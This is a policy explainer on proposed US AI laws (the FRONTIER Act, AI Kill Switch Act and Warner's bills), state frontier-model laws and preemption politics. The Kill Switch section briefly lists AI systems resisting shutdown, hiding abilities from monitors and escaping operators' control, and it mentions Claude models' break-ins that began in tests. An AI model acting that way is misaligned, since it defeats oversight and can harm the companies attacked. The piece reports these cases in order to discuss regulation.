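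### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the broadest of the three in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules for AI companies. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's June framework.

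Larger companies would have more duties. Every developer of a covered model would have to publish a report on it by its release and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to register, publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly outside audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need continuing review by an evaluator licensed by the under secretary. The evaluator would judge whether the company had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, much as FDA reviewers weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. Most violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

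The bill would create a regulator but not a licensing regime, because developers would not need permission to release a model. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model in an emergency, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning that the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

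Suppose Commerce decides that Heron, the model made by the invented company Northfield, could black out a city without human help. The secretary could issue a provisional order on March 1, normally after giving Northfield a chance to fix the problem. Northfield would have until March 11 to request a hearing, and Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse by April 15, but the secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order and renew that order by making new findings. Either order could also cover training and Northfield's own use of Heron. Disobeying could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

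Until Commerce issued a final order, Northfield could challenge the provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. Officials could therefore keep Heron offline for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. By comparison, the controls on Anthropic's Fable lasted 18 days. The Center for American Progress, which wants courts to review any restriction on a model, calls the FRONTIER Act an early attempt to address the problem.

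The bill would limit the president too. Officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, and a company could sue to block any other action taken for that reason. This looks like a response to the June export-control letter, but officials could still give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army. Northfield would then have to prove that the officials' real reason was the one the bill covers.

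### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on July 23. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when a company must slow down or shut off an AI system, after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The department would have to update both definitions every year.

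Covered companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut a system down. Failing to do so could cost up to $2 million a day, and ignoring an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text grants a narrower power, which the secretary could use only after an incident, such as a system resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, escaping its operators' control, or killing at least ten people through behavior nobody intended. Officials could not have used this power against Fable in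 June, when the worry was what a jailbreak might allow hackers to do.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. That might exempt incidents like the Claude models' break-ins, which began in tests. A court might decide that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test, but the bill is unclear on this. The bill would also work poorly for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

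The bill is H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists it as in committee.

### The bill Ted Cruz blocked

On September 29, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Any senator can block such a request by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

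The bill would put an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set binding technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would also need safety plans, and would have 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. This is the closest of the three bills to an FDA for AI, because its main check comes before release. A model that failed a binding standard would presumably have to wait, though access alone wouldn't let the board block a release.

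Warner had introduced a different bill in July that would require companies to give the National Security Agency a model's weights 21 days before release. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that can perform, or could be modified to perform, tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This definition avoids the problems of a computing threshold, but developers might have to guess whether a model met it.

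| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Warner's September bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Systems that took over $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | Frontier models |
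| Main check | Outside reviews; emergency orders | Shutdown orders after an incident | Binding standards; access 45 days before release |
| Highest penalty | $10 million a day; ten years in prison | $20 million a day | No figure reported |
| Status | Proposed in the House in July | In a House committee | Blocked in the Senate on September 29 |

Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He also mentioned the race with China and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

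The complaint about haste is fair, because Warner's bill didn't have a number yet and unanimous consent skips debate and a recorded vote. But Cruz also said he was working on his own bill about catastrophic AI risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, so he was not defending Krishnan's position that the country needs no regulator. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft from Senate negotiators that would give the federal government that blocking power, impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), and override state AI laws. If the draft came from the same talks, Cruz and Warner disagreed largely about who should hold the power and what the states should give up.

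Those talks were in trouble by the day Cruz objected. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had eaten lunch with Trump and the AI executives that day, promised "steady hands at the wheel" and no legislation. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock offerings in history would really regulate themselves if it hurt their share price.

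Some Republicans do want a mandatory check. Josh Hawley of Missouri called for compulsory testing before release in a Washington Post op-ed on September 29. A year earlier, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a bill to have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models. Developers could not deploy a high-risk model without complying, according to CircleID's *US Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems*. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, goes further than any of the bills in the table.

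### Trump's two tools against state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against an attempt to stop states from regulating AI, as the Office of Senator Mark Warner has pointed out. The administration has since issued an order aimed at individual state laws and proposed a national law to replace them.

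The December 2025 order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy and called for recommendations to Congress, according to Lathrop GPM. On *Law, disrupted*, Krishnan described the order as a "tool set" for stopping onerous state laws until Congress acts.

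The order's weakness is that a state law stays in force until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. To win, the task force must persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, and no federal statute covers frontier models in general. The order may still have discouraged some legislators, but it had not stopped the states that mattered most. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published ten months after the order, describes frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois.

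The second tool, the national framework, is a set of recommendations that the White House sent Congress in March 2026. Law, disrupted contains Krishnan's summary of it, which he calls the "four Cs":

- **Creators:** Nobody should be able to release a song that imitates Taylor Swift and pass it off as hers.
- **Communities:** People should have some protection when a company builds a data center near them.
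- **Children:** Models should not encourage children to do things that harm them.
- **Censorship:** Developers should remove political and other bias from their models.

None of the four Cs addresses models that can hack into a power plant. A federal law that contained only these protections while canceling state safety laws would leave frontier models with fewer binding rules than they have now. This is the main reason a bill based on the four Cs alone would struggle to win Democratic votes.

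Obernolte had already tried to combine preemption with safety rules. On June 4, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI, but not how companies build it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) noted that critics consider the building stage the most important for safety.

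The FRONTIER Act is a narrower version of this trade, but its preemption has no end date. States could no longer impose their own disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rules about catastrophic risks on AI developers. They would keep their laws on child safety, consumer protection and government purchasing, and their attorneys general could sue companies for violating certain federal rules.

In late July, Krishnan said he was "very hopeful" about a national law, though he admitted that Congress was difficult to work with. By early December, the framework had led to drafts and negotiations but no law.

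### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and is strictest for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

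The developer must report a serious safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but somewhat stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance supervisor, to oversee frontier developers. That office is probably the closest thing the United States has to a dedicated AI regulator.

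Neither law requires a developer to get permission. Northfield could release Heron in California against its own engineers' advice, as long as it followed its published plan and described the risks honestly. But a company can't easily sell one version of Heron in New York and another in Ohio, so a rule in a large state tends to become a national one. Krishnan complained about this and about the cost of compliance for startups.

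The complaint about cost doesn't fit these two laws well, because their main duties apply only to very large companies. It applies better to the many state laws on subjects such as hiring software, which also affect small businesses. Federal legislators seem to think California's approach is workable, since the FRONTIER Act has very similar rules on safety plans, reports and internal use.

### Krishnan's claims about SB 1047

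Krishnan's main example of a harmful state law was SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Krishnan told Quinn that the bill "essentially tried to ban open source across the country". He said it would have made open models illegal in practice by making chief executives personally and criminally liable for what happened. Newsom argued that the bill focused on the largest models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

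The claim about criminal liability is wrong. An early version would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly lied to the state could have faced charges. Legislators removed that requirement in August 2024, before the final vote. The bill that reached Newsom relied on civil lawsuits by the attorney general, and no version would have sent an executive to prison because a stranger misused a model. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act does include prison terms for people who willfully defy an emergency order.

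The claim about open models greatly exaggerates a reasonable worry. SB 1047 covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Meta's Llama 3.1, then the largest open-weight model from an American company, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. Developers of covered models had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also had to be able to shut down the copies of a model that they controlled, but no others, so publishing the weights would not have broken that rule.

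The bill would have made it legally riskier to release future open models. If someone spent less than $10 million modifying one, the original developer could still have been liable for failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm from the modified version. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so a cautious company might have decided to keep its largest models closed. Krishnan's former firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill partly for this reason. This is a good argument against the liability rule, but the bill would not have banned open models.

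### What the midterms changed

Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3. Reuters reported that month that investors feared the victory would slow the construction of data centers, which voters in many places had just tried to restrict directly. The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and will sit until a few weeks before Trump leaves office. Any bill that has not passed before it meets dies, so the sponsors of all three bills in the table would have to reintroduce them. Schatz had wanted the old Congress to take up AI safety in its last weeks.

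The new Congress can investigate without Trump's agreement. A majority in either house controls that house's committees, which can hold hearings and demand documents. The exemptions in the public-records law do not apply to Congress, so a committee could subpoena the seven-page voluntary framework that the administration refused to give Protect Democracy. The White House might claim executive privilege and fight the subpoena in court, but it would have to justify its secrecy to Congress, which has more power than a nonprofit.

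Democrats can also refuse to pass preemption. Trump wants a national law that overrides state laws, and he can't get it without Democratic votes. This gives Democrats something to trade for a safety board or mandatory testing. They have several proposals to choose from, including a framework on catastrophic risks that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Stronger liability would put pressure on companies without creating an agency, though it too would need Trump's signature or a veto override.

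Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a Trump veto of a bill creating a regulator, since neither party has held two-thirds of both houses since the 1960s. Hawley might vote to override, but Cruz wants preemption and a role for judges, and Johnson has shown little interest in any law. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who suggested in September that companies might accept some form of certification, did not run for reelection.

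An override is possible, however. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and large majorities in both parties overrode him. Supporters of an AI safety board could add it to a similar bill that members are reluctant to let fail. They would still need enough Republicans to support adding the board and keeping it in the bill, which would be much easier after a serious AI accident.
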